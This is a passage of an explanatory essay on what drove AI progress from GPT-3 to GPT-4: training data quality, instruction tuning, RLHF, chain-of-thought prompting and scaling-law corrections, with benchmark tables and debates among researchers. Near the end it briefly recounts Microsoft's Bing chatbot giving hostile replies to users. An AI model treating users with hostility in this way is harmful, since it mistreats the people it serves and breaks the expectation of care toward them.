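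In 2024 a large group of researchers set up a testbed to measure such filters. They published 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text along with fixed training recipes and 53 tests, so that only the choice of data would vary. Filtering with a model turned out to matter most. With their best corpus, DCLM-Baseline, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 billion × 2.6 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

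The model used about a third of GPT-3's compute and scored 64% on MMLU, 20 points more than GPT-3. It did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, and beat MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data, by 6.6 points with 40% less. The models also differ in architecture and length of training, so better data doesn't account for all of the gains.

The mix of sources affects which skills a model learns. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open corpus that combined web pages with books, scientific papers and other specialised text. It included papers written in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, so that models would learn to write them. Every token of code in a training mix takes the place of a token of something else. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 open base models and found that 15% to 25% code gave the best compromise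 between language and programming tests. Adding design choices such as data composition and architecture to model size and token count improved predictions of test scores by 3% to 28%, so size and token count were still the main predictors.

Developers can also train on text that another model has written. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, saves a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation probably helped little with GPT-4, because OpenAI had no better model to learn from. Forethought adds that purely synthetic data often gives worse results than a mixture with some human writing.

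### Data against model design

Analysts usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that this label is misleading because most of the remainder is better data. According to Beren, a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's dataset would do much worse on every benchmark, even if someone could expand that dataset to GPT-4's scale without changing its character. Nobody seems to have trained such a model, which makes it easy to credit scale with gains that came from data.

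Beren's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, and Beren attributes nearly all of the difference to its larger and more closely targeted datasets. Developers also spend heavily on data. Two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Beren says came mostly from large AI companies.

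Beren called the case "theoretically just vibes" and proposed settling it by holding compute fixed, training old and new recipes on old and new data, and seeing where the gains come from. In September 2026 two researchers ran this experiment for the years 2019 to 2025.

The researchers chose a published model recipe and a public corpus to represent each of the seven years. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in architecture, optimiser and training schedule. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered. The researchers used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes at each budget and picked the one with the best balance of parameters and tokens. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and read at most 2,048 tokens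 at a time.

They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and measured efficiency gains against a 2019 baseline, GPT-2's recipe trained on OpenWebText. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found:

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

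The researchers summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as models.

They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

The formula accounts for 88% of the variation. The other 12% is noise or interaction, meaning cases where a recipe works especially well or badly with a particular corpus. The points that a new corpus adds therefore depend little on the recipe, so credit is much easier to divide than in the four-model example, where half of the gain appeared only when both causes were present.

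The separate efficiency gains from the recipe and the corpus multiply to 44, but changing both brought a gain of only about 15. One possible reason is that scores rise steeply with compute in very small runs. A model that already matches the baseline with a tenth of the compute would then lose many points if its compute were cut further, so a better recipe could save little more. Noise may also contribute, since the researchers ran each of the 49 combinations only once.

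Over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the yearly rates would give a factor of 3.2 for data, 1.8 for the model recipe and 3.6 for both. The factor of 1.8 leaves out two improvements that probably mattered for GPT-4: the better balance of model size and data, which the researchers used in every recipe, and the mixture of experts. The low estimate of 8 for architecture and balance includes both improvements but not data. Multiplying it by the 3.2 for data gives about 26, which reduces compute's share of the gain from 67% to 56%. The 56% is probably too low, because separate gains usually overlap.

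### The vintages between GPT-3 and GPT-4

The average rate may not apply to 2020–2023, because the recipes and datasets from that period did badly in the experiment. Models trained on the Pile scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat GPT-2's at budgets up to 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but was worse at 10¹⁹. GPT-3's recipe was sometimes unstable on the Pile, with sudden spikes in the size of its parameter updates. The efficiency gains for NeoX and the Pile are extrapolated, so they are less reliable than the rest.

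They attribute the Pile's result to its contents. Its makers favored variety over filtering and combined 22 sources, including medical papers, GitHub code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates. Much of this text may have done little to help with the OLMES questions, which are in ordinary English. But GPT-4's best-known gains were on a law exam, programming problems and science papers, where such text could well help. A test with more code and law might have ranked the Pile above OpenWebText.

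The small compute budgets also favored OpenWebText, which contains only about 9 billion tokens. A well-balanced run at 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion, so it doesn't have to repeat any text. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would have required 33 passes through OpenWebText, and GPT-4's reported 13 trillion would have required more than 1,400. The researchers expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scale.

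Comparing Gopher with Pythia and Cerebras-GPT also suggests that the Pile held back models trained on it. The two later families used the Pile and needed about ten times Gopher's compute to reach the same score on HellaSwag, one of the ten OLMES tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes replies to the commenter who raised this comparison that data may explain the gap, because Gopher's corpus had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the Pile had. DeepMind may also have had better training methods that it didn't publish. The best private corpora of 2021 could still have been far ahead of the public ones, so the experiment can't show how much OpenAI's own data improved between 2020 and 2022.

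### Whether the results hold for large models

The largest runs in the experiment used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute and 1/2,000,000 of GPT-4's. The two researchers think data quality may matter less at large scale. Poor text crowds out useful text in a small model, which has little capacity, but a very large model may have room for almost everything. A developer who filters too strictly for a very large model also has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

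Some evidence suggests that small training runs can identify the better of two corpora. Another group trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 corpora and scored them on ten tasks. The corpus that scored higher at 150 million parameters also scored higher at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. However, GPT-3 has 175 times as many parameters as their largest model, and the size of the gain may change with scale even if the same corpus remains better.

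The experiment probably also understates the value of work on models. The researchers think this work mainly served to make much larger runs possible. Training becomes unstable as networks grow, and chips run short of memory. Mixtures of experts, better-placed normalisation and more efficient attention address these problems, which barely arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers also tuned less than a developer would, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars suggest.

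However, these experiments left out many ways to improve data. Most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, and they didn't test text written by experts, synthetic text or newly collected sources. OpenAI reportedly used some of these for GPT-4.

### Objections to Beren's argument

Compute still explains most of the difference between the best models and the rest. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute, which is consistent with Beren's claim about what makes up the remainder. Their percentage may also include some of data's contribution, since companies that can afford the most compute can usually afford the best data too. A regression without a measure of data quality would attribute part of the gain from better data to compute.

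Epoch AI accepts that better data matters a great deal but doubts that it accounts for all the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast gains. It also notes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work. Beren similarly describes newer training data as aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, would probably beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that.

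A bigger difficulty for GPT-4 is timing, because Qwen3 appeared in 2025, and the billion-dollar labelling companies and most of the synthetic data also came after GPT-4. Beren describes 2022 to 2024 as a time when developers mainly increased model size, data size and data quality while the core methods hardly changed. This suggests that data contributed to progress in the later part of the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but doesn't show how much.

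### Why loss can hide the gain from data

The best-known estimate of progress, an eight-month halving time, is based on how well models predict standard texts, mainly Wikipedia articles. Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of the test text, and a developer replaces some low-quality web pages in the training data with good mathematical writing. If the model's loss on that 1% falls by a whole point, its average loss falls by only 0.01. The formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues implies that about a quarter more compute would have the same effect at GPT-3's level. Yet the model might solve far more mathematics problems. Byrnes likewise argues that the benefits of data in general show up on benchmarks and in applications but probably not in perplexity.

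Training data can also make loss overstate a model's progress. Training more heavily on Wikipedia lowers the loss on Wikipedia articles, whether or not the model gets better at anything else. Brown and colleagues didn't report results on four standard texts related to Wikipedia, because GPT-3's training data contained them in full.

Researchers also cannot compare two corpora by measuring the loss on held-out text from each, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. The 2026 experiment therefore used test scores, even though they are noisier.

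The halving-time estimate implied a 17-fold efficiency gain and a 60% share for compute. If that estimate missed the gain from data entirely, including it would multiply the efficiency gain by 3.2, to about 54-fold, and lower compute's share to 51% for base models on tests of skill. Compute's real share should be somewhat higher, because the 17-fold figure must already include part of the gain from data.

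## What instruction tuning, RLHF and prompting added

Few people ever used a base model. The public first used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as chatbots, after OpenAI had post-trained them. Post-training made the models far better at doing what users asked but hardly changed their scores on multiple-choice exams, so it accounts for most of the progress on some measures and almost none on others. Much of the improvement people noticed in ChatGPT also came from a better base model, which OpenAI had finished months earlier.

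### How instruction tuning and RLHF work

A base model continues text, so it may follow a user's question with a list of similar questions, because many web pages contain such lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which answers the question.

OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to some 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors themselves and from OpenAI's customers. It then trained GPT-3 to predict these replies, much as it had trained the model to predict web pages. This is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning because people supply the right answer. The model went through the examples 16 times. Its loss on examples it had not seen got worse after the first pass, but people preferred the replies of versions with more training.

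The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The supervised models wrote most of the replies. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so OpenAI got at least about 200,000 comparisons.

With these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that gives each reply a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which reply people will prefer:

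probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A leads by two points, it predicts 88%.

In the last step the supervised model wrote replies to about 31,000 more prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The full objective had three parts:

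reward − β × ln(P_new ÷ P_supervised) + γ × ln P_new(pre-training text)

P_new and P_supervised are the probabilities that the new model and the supervised model give to the same reply, and β and γ set the weight of each part. The β term penalises the model for moving far from the supervised version, because training too hard on the reward score leads to replies that the reward model overrates. The γ term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores on some academic tests, including HellaSwag, reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax", and the γ term removed much of it without making people like the replies less.

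### InstructGPT against GPT-3

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors compared the replies without a reference answer, so the results measure their preferences.

Human evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the small model had used 135 times less pre-training compute.

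GPT-3 had a disadvantage in this test because customers had written the prompts for a model that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the results hardly changed. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

A better prompt for GPT-3 made more difference. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a text to put before every request that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons without this text and 71% with it. On the reward model's log-odds scale, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 points to 0.90, so the prompt closed nearly half of the gap.

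The same scale can separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT beat the supervised-only model of the same size 73.4% of the time, a lead of 1.02. That leaves about 0.72 for the demonstrations, so they account for two-fifths of the total and reinforcement learning for three-fifths. These shares are rough because win rates from separate comparisons don't add up exactly. Taken literally, the win rates would put GPT-3 with the good prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, but the contractors ranked the supervised model higher.

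InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only what is in the supplied text. It improved less on a public test of truthfulness, and it was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

### FLAN and Flan-PaLM

In 2021, Google instruction-tuned FLAN on existing academic datasets for tasks such as question answering, classification and translation, adding a written instruction to each task. This costs much less than hiring people to write replies, because the answers already exist.

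OpenAI tried this approach by fine-tuning the full GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and separately on about a million from T0, a similar collection. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both models did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with good prompting, and worse than the model that had learned from 13,000 demonstrations. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time.

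Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to what customers asked the model to do. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. The model learned less from a million examples that didn't match this mix of tasks than from a few thousand that did.

The ranking could easily be different on academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently found that tuning models on many tasks with instructions improves their performance on tasks they were not tuned on, whether or not the prompt includes solved examples. The most relevant case for GPT-4 is Flan-PaLM, which Google made in 2022 by tuning PaLM this way. It scored 75.2% on MMLU, the best result of any model before GPT-4. U-PaLM, a version of PaLM without this instruction tuning, scored 70.7%. The tuning took only about 0.4% as much compute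 as PaLM's pre-training.

The 4.5-point difference is more than a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because U-PaLM had some extra pre-training and the prompts may have differed. But it suggests that instruction tuning can raise exam-style scores when the tuning tasks resemble exams.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

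Prompting changes a model's input but not its parameters. In chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers at Google published in early 2022, the user's solved examples include the reasoning that leads to each answer. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 eggs and five eggs break. A model that must answer at once has to produce "31" in a single step. A model that has seen worked reasoning first writes that three times 12 is 36, then subtracts five from the 36 it has written. The replies can be ten times as long, and so about ten times as expensive.

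It helps large models most, so the credit again depends on whether compute or the method is added first. Davidson and colleagues compared versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. All three learned from the same number of tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size:

| Task | Smaller model with chain of thought | Larger model it beat, without it | Compute-equivalent gain |
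|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (two sets) | 62 billion | 540 billion | about 9 |
| Common-sense questions about sport | 8 and 62 billion | the next size up | about 9 |
| Joining letters from several words | 8 billion | 540 billion | more than 67 |
| The same, on problems unlike the examples | 62 billion | 540 billion | more than 9 |

The gains were smaller on other mathematical and common-sense tests, and also when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with more recent models.

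Chain-of-thought prompting also affects a well-known comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the GSM-8K mathematics questions. OpenAI's table labels GPT-4's score as a chain-of-thought result, but GPT-3.5's only as a result with five solved examples. If those labels are right, some of the 35-point difference comes from the prompt. GPT-4 had also trained on similar problems, so OpenAI recommends treating its score as something between a fair test and a result of training for the test.

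### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4 and gave them the same multiple-choice questions from 28 exams. These are some of the results:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
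| Medical knowledge self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| SAT writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

RLHF raised the score on 13 exams and lowered it on 15. Many of the changes look large only because the exams are short; the 13-point drop in microeconomics, for example, amounts to four questions. The average also gives a 25-question contest the same weight as a medical test with more than a thousand questions. Weighting the exams by length puts the base model ahead by about 0.2 points, so the sign of the difference is not meaningful.

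OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pre-training. The evidence is good for multiple-choice questions, since the base model and the RLHF model differ only in post-training. But the prompts helped the base model a lot by including a similar exam with worked explanations and having the model write an explanation before choosing an answer. A base model naturally continues that pattern, so the prompt partly substituted for the RLHF that an ordinary user relies on. Given only the question, the base model might have done much worse.

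OpenAI made no such comparison for essays and other written answers. It wrote those questions as plain instructions, which suit a model with RLHF, and said a fair comparison would be difficult. Half of the bar exam's marks come from written work, so the table doesn't show how much RLHF contributed to GPT-4's total of 298.

Gains from pre-training did not necessarily come from more compute, because the data, the balance of model size and training tokens, and probably the architecture had also changed.

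### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT, release by release

OpenAI released several models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and comparing them shows which step changed what. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published a reconstruction of this history two weeks after ChatGPT came out. They worked from OpenAI's papers and documentation and from their own and other researchers' tests:

| Model | Released | What OpenAI did | What changed |
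|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 2020 | Pre-training on text | Fluent text, world knowledge, learning from examples in the prompt |
| text-davinci-001 | before the 002 models | Instruction tuning of GPT-3 | Follows instructions; weak at chain of thought |
| code-davinci-002 | spring or summer 2022 | Training on text and code | Writes code, reasons in steps, reads longer prompts |
| text-davinci-002 | May or June 2022 | Supervised instruction tuning | Better without examples in the prompt, worse with them |
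| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | RLHF | Longer replies; regains some ability to learn from examples |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | RLHF on conversations | Keeps track of a conversation, refuses some questions, learns little from examples |

The biggest change in ability came with code-davinci-002, before the tuning that produced the chat models. Fu and colleagues wrote that it was probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for ordinary language, despite its name, and that many papers had reported their best benchmark results with it. Further tuning made the later models easier to use but reduced some of this performance.

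They suspected that training on code had taught the model to reason step by step. GPT-3 had seen little code and could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. text-davinci-001 was instruction-tuned but still poor at it, so instruction tuning was unlikely to be the cause. PaLM, whose training data included some code, could do it. Programs also resemble step-by-step reasoning because they break a task into small steps.

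Fu and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and it is hard to test with OpenAI's models because several things changed at once. The training data for code-davinci-002 extended to 2021, while GPT-3's ended in 2019. The new model could also read 8,192 tokens, four times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI therefore probably didn't just train the old GPT-3 further, because GPT-3's method of marking word positions does not extend well to longer passages. Fu and colleagues guessed that the new base model was also larger. If so, the release combined training on code, newer data and greater scale, and public information isn't enough to separate their effects. Fu and colleagues proposed comparing three models of 11 or 12 billion parameters, one trained on code, one instruction-tuned and one with neither, but nobody had yet done it.

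Accounts differ on whether code-davinci-002 had any instruction tuning. Fu and colleagues wrote in one passage that it probably did, but called it the base model in another. Other researchers who used it said it had no supervised instruction tuning. If the latter are right, the largest step in the GPT-3.5 line came from pre-training alone.

According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on human demonstrations and on the model's own replies that people had rated highly, while for text-davinci-003 it used a reward model and reinforcement learning. The two models are therefore the closest comparison of RLHF and supervised tuning among OpenAI's products. People who used both usually described the difference as real but modest. One developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year saw the big improvement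 between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one after that. But text-davinci-002 had a new base model as well as instruction tuning, so its improvement over GPT-3 doesn't show the effect of tuning alone.

Benchmark results are similar. Other researchers tested six of these models, from GPT-3 to the model behind ChatGPT, on 21 language-understanding datasets. Improvement from one release to the next was uneven, especially after OpenAI began using RLHF.

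Fu and colleagues concluded that post-training unlocks abilities a model already has rather than adding new ones. InstructGPT's three datasets total 77,000 prompts, while pre-training used hundreds of billions of tokens, and they argued that so little post-training data could hardly teach a model law or chemistry. The GPT-4 exam results, which appeared three months later, fit this well. The account is less convincing for narrower skills, such as knowing when to say "I don't know". Fu and colleagues were themselves surprised to find this skill in ChatGPT, because OpenAI had not designed RLHF for it.

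### What the gains are worth in compute

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gains of many such techniques. Most were above 5, and many were above 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | from 2 to more than 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | more than 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
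| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | more than 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | 10% | unchanged |
| The same, plus a majority vote among many answers | more than 6 in science, more than 2,000 in maths | 10% | more than 16 to 64 times |
| InstructGPT | more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some language tests, none on many | 0.3% | unchanged |

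Multiplying these numbers together, or by the efficiency gains from architecture and data, would give enormous and meaningless totals for several reasons.

Each gain was measured on particular tests, so the total depends on which tests are used. Combining the 67-fold growth in compute and the 17-fold efficiency gain from the perplexity data with the factor of 3,900 would put compute's share at 27%. Replacing that factor with InstructGPT's result on the many tests where it gained nothing would put the share at 60%. Neither number describes GPT-4 in general, and the first mixes a gain in predicting Wikipedia articles with a gain in how much contractors liked the responses.

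Some techniques also overlap. Solved examples in a prompt and instruction tuning both show the model what kind of answer the user wants, so a model that has had one gains less from the other. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was much smaller when GPT-3 had a good prompt, and ChatGPT seems to have learned little from examples. Other pairs strengthen each other. In the table, a majority vote made little difference to the lower bound for science but raised the one for mathematics about 30-fold. Davidson and colleagues say that nobody knows how much the techniques would help in combination, or how the gains change with training compute.

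The numbers also depend on which models existed. Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model with a technique that beat a larger one without it, and took the ratio of their compute. The chain-of-thought gain is "about 9" because the PaLM models compared had 540 and 62 billion parameters, a ratio of 8.7. The "more than 26" for solved examples is the ratio between GPT-3 models of 175 and 6.7 billion parameters. If OpenAI had trained a 1-trillion-parameter model in the same way, that lower bound might have been higher.

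The GPT-3 ratios are probably too high as well. The gain is defined for models that make the best use of their compute, and the largest GPT-3 did not. By DeepMind's formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and training data could have matched its loss with a third of the compute, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already close to the best balance. If scores follow loss, the lower bound of 26 falls to about 9, and the small InstructGPT's lead over the full GPT-3 falls from a factor of 135 to about 50.

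Even the reduced figures are large relative to the cost of the techniques, which was far lower than the cost of any increase in pre-training between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Was RLHF the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT?

In January 2023, Paul Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet important commercially, because training a model to imitate good replies worked nearly as well. Christiano had helped develop RLHF and, until early 2021, had led the OpenAI team that applied it to language models. He was defending that work against the charge, from someone else worried about the risks of AI, that it had sped up AI progress.

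Oliver Habryka, a critic of that work, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, which he thought had led to something like $10 billion of additional investment in AI.

Christiano answered that moving from supervised tuning in text-davinci-002 to RLHF in text-davinci-003 had brought only a modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI trained it to talk to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and surprised people who had not followed the progress since GPT-3. He expected that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this, arguing that good training conversations take a lot of work to write and that RLHF gives developers finer control, especially over the offensive or controversial replies that had made earlier chatbots fail.

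The record contradicts Habryka's premise. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the base model, using newer data, far more code and a longer context window, and added supervised instruction tuning before it used RLHF for text-davinci-003. The code-davinci-002 model already had the abilities that set GPT-3.5 apart from GPT-3, such as programming and step-by-step reasoning. On the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, ChatGPT scored only four points higher than the other GPT-3.5 model tested, and GPT-4 scored 26 points higher than ChatGPT.

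The evidence supports Christiano's claim about imitation less well. In OpenAI's test, contractors preferred the model with reinforcement learning to the supervised one 73.4% of the time. That is a larger improvement than the one from GPT-3 to the supervised model, and it is hard to describe the supervised model as doing "nearly as well". He could fairly reply that the comparison was uneven. The reinforcement learning used another 64,000 prompts, while the supervised model had learned only from demonstrations, without the highly rated model replies that OpenAI added for text-davinci-002. A supervised model trained with the same amount of human work might have come closer.

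Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for its hostile replies to users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that supervised training was no substitute. A commenter objected that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. The chatbot repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002, which had no RLHF, did not. One product whose training is unknown can't settle the question, but it does draw attention to how a model behaves with users who are trying to make it misbehave, which average preference ratings miss.

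Nobody compared two kinds of tuning on the same base model, with equal human effort and the same free website, which would have settled the argument. The closest comparison of the gains from RLHF and from GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's preference tests. Contractors preferred GPT-4's replies to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts, even though both models had had RLHF and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used ten times the training compute. When reinforcement learning was added to a supervised GPT-3, contractors preferred the new model's replies 73.4% of the time, and the addition took a fraction of one per cent of the compute. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the prompts and contractors were different and win rates shrink once both models answer most requests well. But a user who judged the models only by their replies could reasonably have found the step to RLHF as large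 as the step to GPT-4.

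## Which methods and how much money were already available in 2020

In AI forecasting, an overhang is a stock of resources or methods that people could already use to build something much better, but haven't, usually because few expect it to work. Calling the years from GPT-3 to GPT-4 a catch-up implies that an overhang existed in May 2020 and that GPT-4 drew on it. The evidence for this is much stronger for money than for methods. Google's parent company spent as much on research every 13 hours as GPT-4's final training run cost. But several of the methods did not exist yet, and others worked only in very large models.

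### When each ingredient appeared

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which methods went into GPT-4. This table covers the ones that researchers usually credit for progress in these years:

| Ingredient | First appeared | Could OpenAI have used it earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3 already used it |
| Mixture of experts in language models | 2017 | Yes, though the early versions were poor |
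| Evidence that scaling is predictable | December 2017, January 2020 | It already shaped GPT-3 |
| RLHF on language models | 2019 | Yes, on GPT-3 itself |
| A100 chip | May 2020 | No |
| Instruction tuning at scale | 2021 | Yes, at little cost |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | early 2022 | Hardly, because GPT-3 did it badly |
| Better balance of model size and data | March 2022 | Yes, if someone had caught the error |
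| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Only if someone had thought of it |
| H100 chip | September 2022 | No, it came too late even for GPT-4 |

GPT-3's design was already old when it came out. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that it changed little about GPT-2 except to double the text the model could read at once, from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024). He left out that GPT-3 also used a sparser form of attention, but the design was still mostly GPT-2's.

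The evidence that a larger model would be better was also more than two years old. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same datasets. In every field the error fell as a power of the amount of data. For models that predict words the exponent was about −0.066, so ten times as much data cut the loss by 14%. The researchers pointed out that developers could use such curves to work out how much data and computing they would need to reach a target accuracy.

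Those language models were recurrent networks, which Transformers replaced. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues found the same regularity in Transformers as compute varied by a factor of a hundred million, model size by a factor of a million, and data by a factor of more than a hundred. OpenAI relied on this finding when it chose GPT-3's size.

The two studies disagreed about how much text a larger model needs, and that disagreement later proved expensive. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grows more slowly than the data, so a model eight times as large suits about 20 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues thought about five times as much was enough. Neither figure shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text, and the studies used different networks. Still, anyone comparing the papers in early 2020 had a reason to doubt the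 advice to build huge models and train them briefly.

Mixtures of experts had not yet proved useful in 2020. Google researchers had put them into language models in 2017, and Google kept working on them for translation. In May 2022, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI research closely, still hoped that they would become useful instead of being "parlor tricks" for saving compute (*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern, 2022). Gwern later added that the successful designs of 2025 hardly resemble those of 2021. OpenAI could have tried mixtures of experts in 2020, but it would have had to do much of the work that later made them succeed.

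RLHF best fits the view that progress came from catching up on methods that already existed. By Paul Christiano's account, OpenAI tried a prototype on small recurrent language models in 2017 and found it too weak to scale up. A larger team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The follow-up paper made the method look ready for use in products, but OpenAI didn't publish its InstructGPT results until 2022. For much of that time, it was selling access to a version of GPT-3 that often ignored instructions. RLHF took less than 2% as much compute as the model's pre-training.

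Model size also limited which methods worked. Christiano wrote that most techniques meant to build on RLHF, such as having models help people judge answers, did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He had expected them to become interesting with a much smaller version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about a factor of 100.

### An error that small experiments could have caught

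At GPT-3's scale, DeepMind's correction of the balance between model size and data, published in March 2022, had about the same effect as tripling the compute. If the leaked length of GPT-4's training run is right, the run began around May 2022, so OpenAI either reacted very quickly or had already found the error itself.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) helps show whether someone could have found DeepMind's scaling law in 2020. It reproduced the earlier, mistaken law and then removed the causes of the error one at a time, in more than 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Its main measure is the exponent that links the best model size to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, as DeepMind found.

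| Change, each added to those above | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Setup of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser for each model size, with no decay in the learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73, the figure they recommended, to allow for problems with their batch size.)

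Kaplan and colleagues left the network's last layer out of their compute estimates. This layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. It adds roughly 10% to the compute of large models but accounts for up to 90% of the compute in the smallest ones, so the estimates were far too low for small models.

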